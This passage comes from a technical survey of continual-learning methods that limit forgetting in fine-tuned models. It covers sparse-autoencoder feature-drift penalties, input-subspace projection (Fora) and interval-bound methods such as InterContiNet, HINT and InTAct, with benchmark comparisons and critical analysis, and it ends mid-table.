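The weakness is that activation changes on new inputs may not reflect the changes on old ones. Suppose every new fruit in the fruit network has yellowness 0.5 and roundness 0, and training raises unit A's weight on yellowness by 0.1. Unit A's activation rises by 0.05 on the new fruits but by 0.2 on the original grapefruit. A squared penalty is therefore one-sixteenth as large when measured on the new fruits as on the grapefruit.

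Feature distillation applies the same idea to hidden activations, usually on a few stored examples of each old task. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on GeRe, a language-model method, found that matching hidden activations worked better than matching outputs, but that matching the raw activations directly was not the best way to do it. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of direct matching to superposition, which makes a penalty on the whole layer also restrict the concepts that the new task needs to change.

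SAE-FD therefore compares activations after a frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) has converted them into features. After each task, Zhang and colleagues store the activations for some of its texts, which takes about 0.8 GB. During later training, one penalty discourages the whole feature vector from rotating, and a second discourages changes in the strength of features that were active on the stored text. The first penalty also constrains inactive features, because the vector's angle depends on every feature, although Zhang and colleagues present inactive features as free for new tasks to use.

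The weight on these penalties adjusts itself during training. It aims to keep the feature loss at a fixed share $\rho$ of the total:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{L_{\text{task}}}{L_{\text{features}}}$$

This gives strong protection at the start of a task, when the task loss is high and features have barely moved. But if drift later doubles the feature loss while the task loss stays the same, the target weight halves. On TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks, Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 52.7%, which is 2.3 points above the strongest published method they compared with theirs. Accuracy on old tasks fell by 0.46 points on average.

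Methods can deal with missing old inputs by storing examples, measuring drift on the new task, collecting substitutes, or keeping only the range of each unit's old activations, as interval penalties do.

### A drift limit for each feature

Ning and colleagues also use a frozen SAE, but they give each feature a limit on how far it may move. They define the drift of feature $i$ as its average change over a set of texts,

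$$d_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f_i - f_i^{\text{ref}}\big|$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's current activation at a token and $f_i^{\text{ref}}$ is its activation in a reference model.

Next, they estimate which features the new task uses. They run the task's text through the pretrained model, average each feature's activation, and divide by the largest average, which gives every feature a relevance between 0 and 1. Features with similar directions have similar effects on later layers, so they also add the relevance of each feature's ten nearest neighbours, multiplied by each neighbour's cosine similarity to the feature. The total, capped at 1, is the feature's mask value $m_i$. For example, a feature with relevance 0.05 whose only relevant neighbour has relevance 0.8 and cosine similarity 0.5 gets a mask value of 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45.

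Training then has to reduce the task loss under two constraints:

$$d_i \le \varepsilon_s \ \text{ for features to keep}, \qquad d_i \ge \varepsilon_p\,m_i \ \text{ for features in use}$$

The minimum prevents the model from avoiding forgetting by learning nothing. Any sufficiently large movement satisfies it, regardless of direction or whether it helps the task. Ning and colleagues set both thresholds from how far features drift when the model learns the first task without protection. The limit $\varepsilon_s$ is the 90th percentile of drift among features to keep, and the minimum $\varepsilon_p$ is the 25th percentile among the most relevant features.

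Gradient descent can't easily enforce thousands of constraints, so they turn each into a penalty. The standard method multiplies each violation by a number $\mu_i$ and adds it to the loss. If $\mu_i$ is constant, the penalty pushes a feature towards zero drift even when it is already within its limit. Ning and colleagues instead let $\mu_i$ take its most demanding value, but subtract a cost $a\mu_i^2$ so that it stays finite. The penalty is then the largest value, over all $\mu_i$ from zero upwards, of

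$$\mu_i v_i - a\mu_i^2, \qquad \text{where } v_i = d_i - \varepsilon_s$$

If the drift is within the limit, $v_i$ is zero or negative, so the best choice is $\mu_i = 0$ and the penalty disappears. Otherwise the best choice is $\mu_i = v_i/2a$, which gives a penalty of $v_i^2/4a$. Treating the minimum in the same way leads to the full loss for $F$ features:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{F}\sum_i p_i\max(0,\,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_i \max(0,\,\varepsilon_p m_i-d_i)^2$$

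Here $p_i$ is how strongly to preserve feature $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties. This shape, called a squared hinge, is flat up to the threshold and then rises slowly, so features that slightly exceed the threshold incur only a small penalty.

EWC is the special case of this loss that uses weights in place of features, takes the weights after the previous task as the reference, sets $p_i$ to the diagonal Fisher information, sets the limit to zero and drops the minimum. Because the two methods differ in several ways at once, it is harder to tell which difference is responsible for a better result.

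### With and without stored text

The data-free variant keeps nothing from old tasks that could identify their features. It preserves every feature in proportion to how little the new task uses it, so $p_i = 1 - m_i$. It measures drift on the new task's text, always relative to the original pretrained model. If an earlier task changed a feature that the current task doesn't use, the penalty can therefore pull that feature back towards its pretrained value. The limit $\varepsilon_s$ allows some change from that value. Features that both tasks use get little protection because the mask assigns them to the new task.

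The replay variant stores 200 sequences per task, along with the model's hidden activations on them at the end of that task. Each training step runs the current model on four of these sequences and compares its activations with the stored ones. The variant penalises changes in every feature, using values from before the SAE sets weak features to zero, because after that step an inactive feature's value is always zero and doesn't show how close the feature is to becoming active. Each feature may move by one standard deviation of its stored values before the penalty applies.

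The replay variant hardly selects features, so it is closer to matching the whole layer within a tolerance than to protecting a few chosen concepts. Before thresholding, each SAE feature value is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant. The SAE has 16,384 features and the Gemma-2 9B layer has only 3,584 activations, so holding all those sums fixed would normally hold the entire layer fixed. The SAE still determines how much each direction counts.

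### Results against EWC and SAE-FD

Ning and colleagues tested both variants on TRACE and on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. The figures are average final scores over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, from three training runs each.

| Method | Kept from old tasks | TRACE, Gemma | MedCL, Gemma | TRACE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.556 |
| EWC | Weights and importance scores | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.564 |
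| Data-free variant | Feature masks | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.575 |
| SAE-FD | Text and activations | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| Replay variant | Text and activations | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| O-LoRA | A separate adapter per task | 0.627 | 0.509 | 0.602 |

The data-free variant beat EWC in all three comparisons, but by only 0.011 to 0.024. On Gemma, the margins were about one standard deviation between training runs, and the two methods learned new TRACE tasks about equally well. On Llama, EWC retained more (0.973 against 0.930) but the data-free variant learned more (0.620 against 0.578), so the final score there partly depends on each method's balance between retention and new learning.

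The data-free variant's lead over EWC on TRACE with Gemma also depends on a single task. On financial sentiment, the second task in the sequence, the data-free variant finished at 0.700 and EWC at 0.391. EWC did better on five of the other seven tasks. Without the financial task, EWC would average 0.543 and the data-free variant 0.517. The margin on MedCL is spread more evenly across tasks, but there the data-free variant scored only 0.019 higher than training without protection.

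With stored text, the replay variant did about as well as SAE-FD on TRACE and much better on MedCL. The difference on MedCL again came mostly from one task, PubHealth, which tests claims about public health. The replay variant scored 0.862 on it and SAE-FD scored 0.231, which accounts for over 60% of the difference in their averages.

O-LoRA had the highest score on TRACE with both models. It restricts weights rather than activations, giving each task its own adapter and keeping the adapters orthogonal to one another. Its storage grows with every task, and it did far worse than the replay variant on MedCL.

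### What the comparisons leave open

The amount of tuning differed between methods. Ning and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for Gemma from four values on validation data, and EWC's $\lambda$ from four more widely spaced values. They ran SAE-FD with the settings from its original paper, so unsuitable settings may account for some of its disadvantage on MedCL. On the validation data, which left out the financial task, the best EWC run scored 0.554 and the best data-free run 0.549.

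The minimum-movement term is another difference that has nothing to do with the choice between weights and features. In single runs on TRACE, the final scores were:

- 0.351 with neither penalty
- 0.385 with only the minimum
- 0.480 with only the drift limit
- 0.538 with both

A limit on feature drift alone scored below the 0.524 that EWC averaged in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the limit-only result comes from one run, but it suggests that the minimum may be responsible for the data-free variant's advantage. Adding the minimum raised retention from 0.845 to 0.908 and slightly improved new learning. Ning and colleagues think the minimum directs the update towards features that the task uses. Nobody has tested EWC with a similar term.

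On MedCL, using stored data raised the score from 0.501 to 0.620 and mattered more than the choice between penalising changes in weights and penalising changes in features. Replaying old text alone is also a strong alternative. On TRACE, mixing 2% of each old task's examples (100 per task) into later training gave 0.534, and mixing in 10% (500 per task) gave 0.542. The replay variant scored 0.559 with 200 sequences. Matching activations may extract a little more from each stored example, but the difference is small relative to the variation between runs.

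These results are reasonable evidence that penalties on activations can match EWC without old data and outperform it when some old data is available. They don't establish that protecting features is better than protecting weights.

### Storage and training time

A data-free mask takes 197 KB per task, because it holds 16,384 four-byte numbers for each of three layers. EWC stores a copy of the trained weights and an importance score for each weight, which took 6.5 GB for the 864 million adapter weights in this experiment.

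The ratio of about 33,000 to 1 exaggerates the practical difference because the data-free variant also needs its SAEs, which have 352 million parameters and take about 0.7 GB at 16-bit precision. The mask is needed only while its own task is training, and EWC can add up importance scores across tasks, as it did in these experiments. Neither method's storage therefore has to grow with each task, and a fairer comparison is about 0.7 GB in total for the data-free variant against 6.5 GB for EWC. The replay variant's stored activations take 1.4 GB per task and accumulate to about 11 GB after eight tasks.

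Each training step took 1.70 seconds without protection, 1.80 with EWC, 1.88 with the data-free variant, 2.26 with the replay variant and 6.54 with SAE-FD. These times exclude training an SAE. Google has published SAEs for Gemma, but Ning and colleagues had to train their own for Llama because the public ones reconstructed only about 57% of the variation in the activations. None of these methods slows the finished model.

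### Confining the update and anchoring features

Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, combine a penalty on weights with a penalty on a small set of features. They study how much of a pretrained model's general ability survives a single round of fine-tuning, rather than a sequence of tasks.

They first choose two sets of features from a frozen SAE. The task set contains the features with the largest estimated effect on the new task's loss. The retention set contains the features outside the task set that are most active on the new task's inputs. This choice needs no old data, and it fits Masip and colleagues' prediction that features are most at risk when a new task activates them often but does not need them.

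If $U$ holds perpendicular unit vectors that span the task features' directions, and $f_{\text{ret}}$ lists the retention features' activations, the two penalties are

$$L_{\text{confine}} = \left\|(I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta W\right\|_F^2, \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left\|f_{\text{ret}}^{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{ret}}^{\text{old}}(x)\right\|^2$$

The confine term penalises weight changes that write outside the task directions, and the anchor term penalises changes in the retention features on the new task's inputs.

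Confinement alone can't control drift, because the SAE's features overlap. Suppose a layer has two units, the task direction is (1, 0), and the SAE reads a retention feature as 0.6 times the first unit plus 0.8 times the second. An update that moves the activations by $t$ along the task direction satisfies the confinement, but it changes the retention feature by $0.6t$, and the confinement doesn't limit $t$.

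Kowsar and colleagues prove a general version for the case in which only the layer just before the SAE changes. Write $W_{\text{ret}}$ for the SAE weights that read the retention features and $\Sigma$ for the uncentred covariance of the layer's inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(W_J\,\Delta W\,\Sigma_A\,\Delta W^{\top}W_J^{\top}\right) \;\le\; L_{\text{anchor}} \;\le\; \mathrm{tr}\left(W_{\text{ret}}\,\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^{\top}W_{\text{ret}}^{\top}\right)$$

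The upper bound holds because replacing negative values with zero can't increase the difference between two numbers. The lower bound includes only the features $J$ that stay active on every input in a set $A$, so none of their values are replaced. If a task direction overlaps with one of these features and the inputs in $A$ activate the update, the lower bound grows with the square of the update's size.

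The upper bound has the same form as the Kronecker-factored weight penalty, $\mathrm{tr}(B\,\Delta W\,A\,\Delta W^{\top})$, with $B = W_{\text{ret}}^{\top}W_{\text{ret}}$ and $A = \Sigma$. In this simplified case, a suitable weight penalty could therefore limit the same drift as the anchor does. When earlier layers also change, the anchor has the advantage of measuring their effects directly.

### Hard projection hurt retention

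Kowsar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to recognise aircraft or bird species. They then tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images it had not seen during fine-tuning. Its accuracy there was 78.2% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was:

| Added to an ordinary low-rank adapter | After aircraft (%) | After birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.1 | 59.5 |
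| Confine term | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Anchor term | 66.2 | 70.6 |
| Both terms | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Hard projection onto the task directions | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Hard projection and anchor term | 63.8 | 69.4 |

Forcing the update to lie entirely within the task directions was worse than no protection. The bounds explain how this could happen, but they don't fully explain the difference between hard and soft confinement. At the strongest setting of the soft confine term, almost none of the update lay outside the task directions, yet with the anchor the model scored 70.9% after learning aircraft, compared with 63.8% for hard projection with the same anchor. This may be because the soft method also produced smaller updates than methods that restrict only where an update lies.

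The two terms together raised retention without lowering accuracy on aircraft or birds. Over ten image tasks, average accuracy on four general tests rose from 74.1% to 80.2% for the ordinary adapter. Accuracy on the new tasks also rose slightly, whereas Si and Qin's anchoring made new tasks harder to learn. The two terms did lower new-task accuracy in some cases, such as house numbers, where it fell from 89.4% to 85.8%.

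In a similar experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B to follow instructions with an ordinary adapter reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 61.5% to 27.6%. With both terms, accuracy fell only to 43.5%. For one of the six kinds of adapter tested, retention improved but instruction-following fell from 5.0 to 4.4 on a ten-point scale.

The comparison also omits methods that penalise changes to individual weights, as EWC does. Most of the rival methods instead restrict the update to a subspace. On aircraft, the confine term, which acts only on weights, helped as much as the anchor. The experiments therefore support combining the two kinds of constraint more than replacing one with the other.

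### How many features to anchor

After training on aircraft, anchoring the 128 most active features outside the task set gave 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while anchoring all features outside the task set gave 66.4%. Matching the whole representation without an SAE gave 64.8%. Anchoring a random set of 128 features gave 69.2%, and choosing the features by their activity on CIFAR-100 images, the kind used in the retention test, gave 69.5%.

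Concentrating the penalty on strongly active features seems to matter more than leaving the others free. When Kowsar and colleagues anchored all active features but weighted each by its average activation, retention rose to 73.0%, slightly above the result with selection. The unweighted all-feature penalty probably did worse because it spread its strength over thousands of weakly active features. Selection is still useful in practice because a person can inspect 128 features more easily than several thousand.

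On Llama, the choice mattered less. Average accuracy on three knowledge tests was 22.6% with the most active features, 22.1% with random ones and 21.7% with SAE-FD's penalty.

### Does the drift cause the forgetting?

In the runs where Kowsar and colleagues measured both drift in the retention features and accuracy on general images, accuracy tended to be lower when drift was greater. The correlation was −0.63 after training on aircraft, −0.70 after birds and −0.87 after textures.

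These figures pool runs with and without the anchor, and the anchored runs cluster at low drift and high retention. The anchor reduces drift by design, so if it also preserved accuracy in some other way, such as by keeping weight changes small, the same correlation would appear. The correlation among unanchored runs alone would be more informative.

They also removed the retention features from fine-tuned models, and general accuracy fell by about ten points. Removing an equal number of random active features had almost no effect. This shows that the models use the selected features, but removing them is also a much larger intervention. In the selection experiment, the selected features accounted for 53% of total activation on the task's inputs, compared with under 4% for a random set.

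Another test varied the strength of the retention features in the original model. Amplifying them by 50% lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 86.0% to 85.0%, and removing them lowered it to 80.5%. Fine-tuning on aircraft with an ordinary adapter lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 25 points. Weakened or amplified retention features are therefore unlikely to account for most of the forgetting, though features shifted to wrong values could do more harm than missing ones.

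The confine term is another reason for doubt, because it raised retention by 13 points after aircraft and 7 after birds even though it did not by itself prevent the retention features from drifting. Part of the forgetting therefore probably came from changes elsewhere in the network.

The anchor experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations because they deliberately change the drift. Adding only the anchor raised CIFAR-100 accuracy after training on aircraft from 53.1% to 66.2%. This supports the view that drift contributes to forgetting, but penalising drift also restricts the weight changes that produce it, and some of those changes might have caused forgetting in another way. Drift also isn't sufficient for forgetting, since Si and Qin's replay networks kept their old skills while their activations moved.

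### Protecting the inputs that an old skill uses

A hard projection can help if it restricts what an update reads instead of where it writes. Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, run unlabelled examples of an old skill through a language model and record the inputs to each layer. They find the 16 directions $Q$ along which these inputs are strongest, and remove them from what the main part of the update can read:

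$$\Delta W = P_U\,M\,(I-QQ^{\top}) + U_2 D V_2^{\top}$$

Most of the learning takes place in the matrix $M$. Because $(I-QQ^{\top})x = 0$ for any input $x$ in the span of the protected directions, $M$ has no effect on such an input. $P_U$ also removes any part of $M$'s output that lies along the directions where the original weights have their strongest outputs. The last term rescales the weaker components of the original weights, so the model can still adjust slightly even on protected inputs.

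The result therefore doesn't contradict the failure of hard projection in Kowsar and colleagues' experiment, where the projection constrained the direction of the output change but not its size. If an update acts only on input directions orthogonal to an old input, the output for that input doesn't change at all. Gradient Projection Memory uses the same principle, but Zhou and Xie build it into the form of the update.

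Researchers tested the method on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In one experiment, a model that could already translate learned to convert sentences into logical forms. In another, a model trained on school mathematics learned to translate. Lower perplexity indicates better translation.

| Method | New: logical forms (%) | Old: translation perplexity | Old: mathematics after learning translation (%) |
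|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | – | 4.35 | 49.7 |
| No protection | 99.0 | 4.74 | 47.4 |
| EWC | 98.8 | 4.77 | 47.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 92.1 | 4.39 | 48.3 |
| Projection based on the weights | 98.9 | 4.86 | 47.1 |
| Fora | 98.7 | 4.39 | 48.8 |

Fora preserved the old skill better than unprotected training in all five runs of both experiments. Learning without Forgetting preserved translation equally well, but the model learned the new task less well. In the second experiment, translation quality was slightly lower with Fora than with unprotected training.

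EWC performed about the same as no protection throughout, as would be expected if its penalty was too weak. The comparison is therefore poor evidence against weight protection in general.

The most useful ablation changes only the source of the protected input directions. Taking them from the old skill's activations instead of the weights lowered translation perplexity from 4.86 to 4.39 and raised the mathematics score from 47.1% to 48.8%. The activation version used 16 protected directions, compared with 100 for the weight version.

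It is less clear that these directions are specific to the old skill. In the mathematics experiment, protecting four directions worked about as well as protecting 64. Zhou and Xie don't subtract the average activation before finding the directions, so the strongest one probably lies close to that average, which many kinds of text may share. Protecting directions taken from unrelated text would be a good control.

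### Constraining weights and activations to keep safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data is harmless. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* by collecting prompts that the original model correctly refuses and applying two constraints.

The first method works much like Fora's projection. It finds the directions that a layer's inputs hardly use on the harmful prompts, and allows weight updates to read only from those. The second method passes batches of harmful prompts through the model during fine-tuning and penalises changes in the SAE features associated with refusal. The SAE is trained for this purpose on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses.

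They argue that neither constraint is enough alone. A weight constraint is not enough, they say, because inherited drift can change a layer's output even if the layer's own weights stay fixed. As before, this shows only that protecting one layer is insufficient.

Peng and colleagues' argument against using only an activation penalty is stronger. The penalty holds activations steady on a set of reference prompts, but the weights can still change in ways that affect how the model responds to a harmful request unlike any of them. Limiting the size of the weight changes would reduce this risk. Peng and colleagues instead use a projection, also computed from harmful prompts, so it protects the model's behaviour on new requests only if they activate roughly the same directions as the collected ones.

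They report that, on four language models, the combination produced the least harmful output of the defences they compared. In Kowsar and colleagues' ablation, soft confinement and anchoring worked better together than either alone, which also supports combining constraints. But adding hard projection to the anchor made retention worse, so the kind of weight constraint matters.

### When the sparse autoencoder misses a feature

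An SAE describes a layer only approximately. The one Ning and colleagues trained for Llama reconstructed about 90% of the variation in its activations. The data-free variant measures drift only in features that pass the SAE's activation threshold, so it does not penalise a change that leaves every feature below its threshold.

Penalising changes in only a few selected features leaves more of the activation space unconstrained. Kowsar and colleagues use a layer of CLIP with 768 units, so anchoring 128 features leaves at least 640 dimensions unconstrained, and changes along any of them can cause forgetting.

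The method can help preserve old abilities even when the SAE fits the new task badly. On dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes, the SAE captured only 23% of the variation, yet the two terms raised general accuracy from 70.9% to 77.9%. The general tests used photographs, which the SAE fitted much better, so this result gives little evidence about whether the method helps when the SAE fits the old abilities badly.

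Fine-tuning can also make a good SAE outdated. Because the SAE stays frozen, its features can appear to change greatly while the raw activations barely move, as happened in Chopra's experiments. A penalty on those features would then resist a small rotation that later layers might have handled. Fine-tuning may also create features that the original SAE has no direction for, and these methods would not limit those features separately. Kowsar and colleagues measured their SAE's fit before fine-tuning, so their figures can't show how quickly fine-tuning makes the SAE outdated.

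Retraining the SAE after each task could restore the fit. But a retrained SAE may divide the activations into different features, so the old masks and limits would no longer refer to the same features. Matching the old features to the new ones would require activations from both models on the same inputs, preferably inputs that use the old skills.

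## Keeping a layer's behaviour fixed within old activation ranges

Storing old activations for a language model can take gigabytes, but storing the range of values each unit took on old tasks takes only two numbers per unit. Training on new tasks can then penalize how much a layer's output could change anywhere within those ranges, without using any old inputs. The calculation uses interval arithmetic, which earlier methods applied to weights.

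### Arithmetic with ranges

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers. The sum of $[a, b]$ and $[c, d]$ is $[a+c,\ b+d]$. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$, so $[1, 2]$ times −3 is $[-6, -3]$. The result always contains every value that numbers in the original ranges could produce.

Suppose each first-layer weight in the fruit network may move by up to 0.1 while the readout stays fixed. For the original grapefruit, unit A then lies in [2.7, 3.3] and unit B in [0.7, 1.3], so the score, A minus twice B, lies between 2.7 − 2.6 = 0.1 and 3.3 − 1.4 = 1.9. No allowed change can make the network classify this grapefruit as a banana, and the earlier harmful update, which cut the score to 0.1, is the worst case. This guarantee covers every allowed setting of the weights, but only for this input. For the flatter grapefruit, with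 roundness 0.9, the score range is −0.17 to 1.57, so there is no such guarantee.

### A guarantee from bounded weights

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, built a method called InterContiNet on this calculation. Each weight has an interval, and the network makes predictions with the weights at the centres. When a new task arrives, training moves the centres within the old intervals. It then gives each weight the widest new interval that fits inside the old one, and shrinks these intervals until they are safe for the new task.

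The method compares the lowest possible logit for an example's correct class with the highest possible logit for every other class. If the correct class's logit is still higher, the network classifies that example correctly with any weights inside the intervals. The method stops shrinking the intervals once the share of examples that pass this test reaches a chosen fraction of the network's accuracy. In one experiment the network reached 95.3% on its first task, so a threshold of 95% guaranteed an accuracy of at least 0.95 × 95.3% = 90.5% on that task. All later weights must lie inside these intervals, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as tasks accumulate. But it applies only to the training examples, and accuracy on new examples could fall further.

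InterContiNet needs two extra numbers per weight, the same as the version of EWC that adds up importance across tasks. Its average accuracies (%) after five two-class tasks were:

| Benchmark and setting | EWC | Learning without Forgetting | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 76.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 |
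| Split CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 67.3 | 93.0 | 72.6 |
| Split CIFAR-10, domain-incremental | 70.3 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 11.8 | 13.9 | 19.1 |

The guarantee behind the CIFAR-10 figures was very weak. Wołczyk and colleagues set the threshold to 10%, so a network with 90% accuracy on a task was guaranteed an accuracy of at least 9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. In practice, networks did much better than their guarantees. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% even with a threshold of only 5%.

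The class-incremental result on digits shows the drawback of a stronger guarantee. The threshold was 80%, so if the network met it on every task, its average accuracy just after learning each task was at most about 40.7/0.8 = 51%. Most of the shortfall would then come from learning new digits badly rather than from forgetting old ones.

### Why the bounds widen with depth

Some widening is real, because small weight changes can add up across layers, as in the earlier 48-layer example. But interval arithmetic adds further widening that isn't real, because it treats related values as independent. If $x$ lies in [0, 1], then $x - x$ is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives [−1, 1]. The same thing happens between layers. Suppose two units each range from −1 to 1, and every layer rotates the activations by 45 degrees. Ten rotations return the square of possible activations to where it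 started. But interval arithmetic encloses the tilted square in a larger upright one after each layer, which widens the ranges by a factor of 1.41 every time and gives a range of −32 to 32 after ten layers.

A deep network therefore needs very narrow weight intervals for a useful guarantee, which leaves little room to learn. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations using running averages, is also a problem because nobody can know in advance how those averages will change. Wołczyk and colleagues used older architectures without it for this reason.

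*HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) moved the intervals to a much smaller space. Each task gets a short vector, called an embedding, which a second network (a hypernetwork) turns into all the weights of the main network. The method puts a box around each embedding, which the hypernetwork turns into intervals for the weights. During later tasks, a penalty keeps the hypernetwork's output steady at the centre and two opposite corners of each old box.

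In one version of HINT, every box contains the origin, so all the boxes overlap, and an embedding from the overlap can produce a single set of weights for every task. HINT's theorem states that these weights cause no forgetting, provided the final hypernetwork still produces good weights throughout each old task's box. That condition is most of what one would want the theorem to prove, and the penalty checks only three points in each box.

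With a separate embedding for each task, HINT reached 79.2% accuracy on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, compared with 42.0% for InterContiNet. With one embedding shared across five larger CIFAR-100 tasks, its accuracy was only about 15%. For convolutional networks, HINT replaces the full interval calculation with two ordinary passes, one with every weight at its lower end and one with every weight at its upper end. This makes training easier and allows batch normalisation, but weights between these extremes can give worse outputs than either, so the result is no longer a bound.

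### Bounding one layer over a box of activations

Krukowski and colleagues introduced InTAct in November 2025 and have since revised it. It records the range of each unit's activations and bounds the change in one layer at a time. Because it never passes intervals from layer to layer, it avoids the widening. They mainly apply it to prompt-based image classifiers, in which a frozen vision transformer turns an image into a summary vector of 768 activations and a trainable classifier takes that vector as input. As described earlier, changing the prompts can still shift this vector.

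After each task, InTAct passes the training images through the network once more and stores an interval of activation values for each unit. Together, these intervals form a box. In the main setting, each interval contains about 90% of the unit's values, so it seems to run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Leaving out the extremes prevents a few unusual images from stretching the interval.

After the next task, each interval expands to include the unit's range on that task. If a unit ranged over [0, 1] on one task and [3, 4] on the next, its cumulative interval is [0, 4], including the gap between 1 and 3. Storage therefore stays at two numbers per unit however many tasks the network learns.

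While the network learns a new task, output $i$ of the protected layer changes by $\Delta w_i \cdot z + \Delta b_i$ for an activation vector $z$. Here $\Delta w_i$ and $\Delta b_i$ are the changes in that output's weights and bias (a constant added to the output) since the previous task. Write $\underline z$ and $\overline z$ for the lower and upper corners of the box, and split the weight changes into their positive and negative parts, so that $\Delta w_i = \Delta w_i^+ - \Delta w_i^-$. The lowest and highest possible changes are

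$$\underline\delta_i = \Delta w_i^+ \cdot \underline z - \Delta w_i^- \cdot \overline z + \Delta b_i, \qquad \overline\delta_i = \Delta w_i^+ \cdot \overline z - \Delta w_i^- \cdot \underline z + \Delta b_i$$

These bounds are exact, because each activation enters the sum only once. To get the drift loss, InTAct squares the two bounds for each output and adds the squares, then averages these sums over the layer's $N$ outputs and multiplies the average by a strength $\lambda$.

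Suppose the layer has two inputs, which stayed in the box [0, 1] by [2, 4] on old tasks. Training changes the two weights by 0.1 and −0.05 and the bias by 0.1, so the output changes by $0.1z_1 - 0.05z_2 + 0.1$. Within the box, this change ranges from −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 at (0, 4) to 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1 at (1, 2). At (3, 3), outside the box, it is 0.3 − 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25.

InTAct's theorem turns a small drift loss into a bound for every activation vector. If the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, then

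$$|\Delta f_i(z)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{N\varepsilon}{\lambda}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2N\varepsilon}{\lambda}}\;\sum_j \frac{d_j(z)}{D_j}$$

where $\Delta f_i(z)$ is the change in output $i$, $D_j$ is the width of the box along unit $j$, and $d_j(z)$ is how far $z$ lies outside the box in that direction. Inside the box every $d_j$ is zero and only the first term remains.

In the example, with $\lambda = 1$ and one output, the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the theorem bounds the change inside the box by 0.14. The actual change there is at most 0.1. The point (3, 3) is outside the box by 2 along the first unit, whose interval has width 1, so the bound at that point is 0.14 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.54. The actual change there is exactly 0.25.

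### The drift loss as a penalty on weights

Krukowski and colleagues contrast InTAct with methods such as EWC that restrict weights, and describe the layer as free to adapt outside the box. But the drift loss depends only on the changes in the weights and biases once the box is fixed. Writing $c$ for the centre of the box and $r_j$ for half its width along unit $j$, each output contributes

$$\underline\delta^{\,2} + \overline\delta^{\,2} = 2\,(\Delta w \cdot c + \Delta b)^2 + 2\Big(\sum_j |\Delta w_j|\,r_j\Big)^2$$

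If every interval has some width, the second term is zero only when every weight change is zero, and the first term is then zero only when the bias change is zero too. A linear change that is zero throughout such a box is zero everywhere, so a drift loss of exactly zero would freeze the layer completely. The exception is a unit that never varied on old tasks. If it was always 0, for example, new tasks can change its outgoing weights without increasing the drift loss.

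The layer can therefore learn because some drift in its behaviour is tolerated within the old activation ranges. Weights can change more when their input units have narrow ranges. Other parts of the network, such as the prompts, can still change.

This makes InTAct closely related to the covariance penalty described earlier, but InTAct measures weight changes by their worst-case effect within the box rather than their average effect on old inputs. Suppose a unit's 100 inputs always rise and fall together between 0 and 1. If all its weights increase by 0.01, the output changes by up to 1. The box gives the correct range for this change, 0 to 1, while a diagonal weight penalty underestimates the joint effect. If half the weights increase by 0.01 and half decrease by 0.01, the effects always cancel, but the box gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5. This harmless change adds 0.5 to the loss, half as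 much as the first change.

The box is too strict here because it doesn't record which units vary together. A covariance matrix would, but for 768 units it has 589,824 entries (about half of them duplicates), compared with 1,536 numbers for the box. InTAct therefore rules out some harmless weight changes, but it needs very little storage and bounds the worst case.

### Keeping old images in the box

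In the two-term formula for drift, the drift loss limits only the part caused by the layer's own weights. InTAct therefore adds three losses that act on the summary vectors:

- Feature consistency penalises the squared distance between an image's current vector and the one the previous model gives it. This is feature distillation measured on the new task's images, so it shares the weakness that new inputs may not reveal how old ones move.
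- Compactness pulls the vectors of a new task towards their mean, which keeps that task's box small.
- Alignment pulls the centre of each new batch towards the centre of the old box, but only along units where the two ranges don't overlap. This limits how much the box has to grow.

Alignment could be risky in the class-incremental setting because it moves new classes towards the region where the classifier must keep its old outputs. Krukowski and colleagues mostly tested InTAct in the domain-incremental setting, where the old outputs are often correct for new images too.

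### How much accuracy improves

The main experiments added InTAct to KA-Prompt, a 2025 method that aligns the prompts it learns for different domains. The benchmarks contain photographs, drawings and corrupted images. DomainNet has six tasks, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C have 15 each, and ImageNet-Mix has 30. The average accuracies (%) after the last task were:

| Method | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-Mix | Average |
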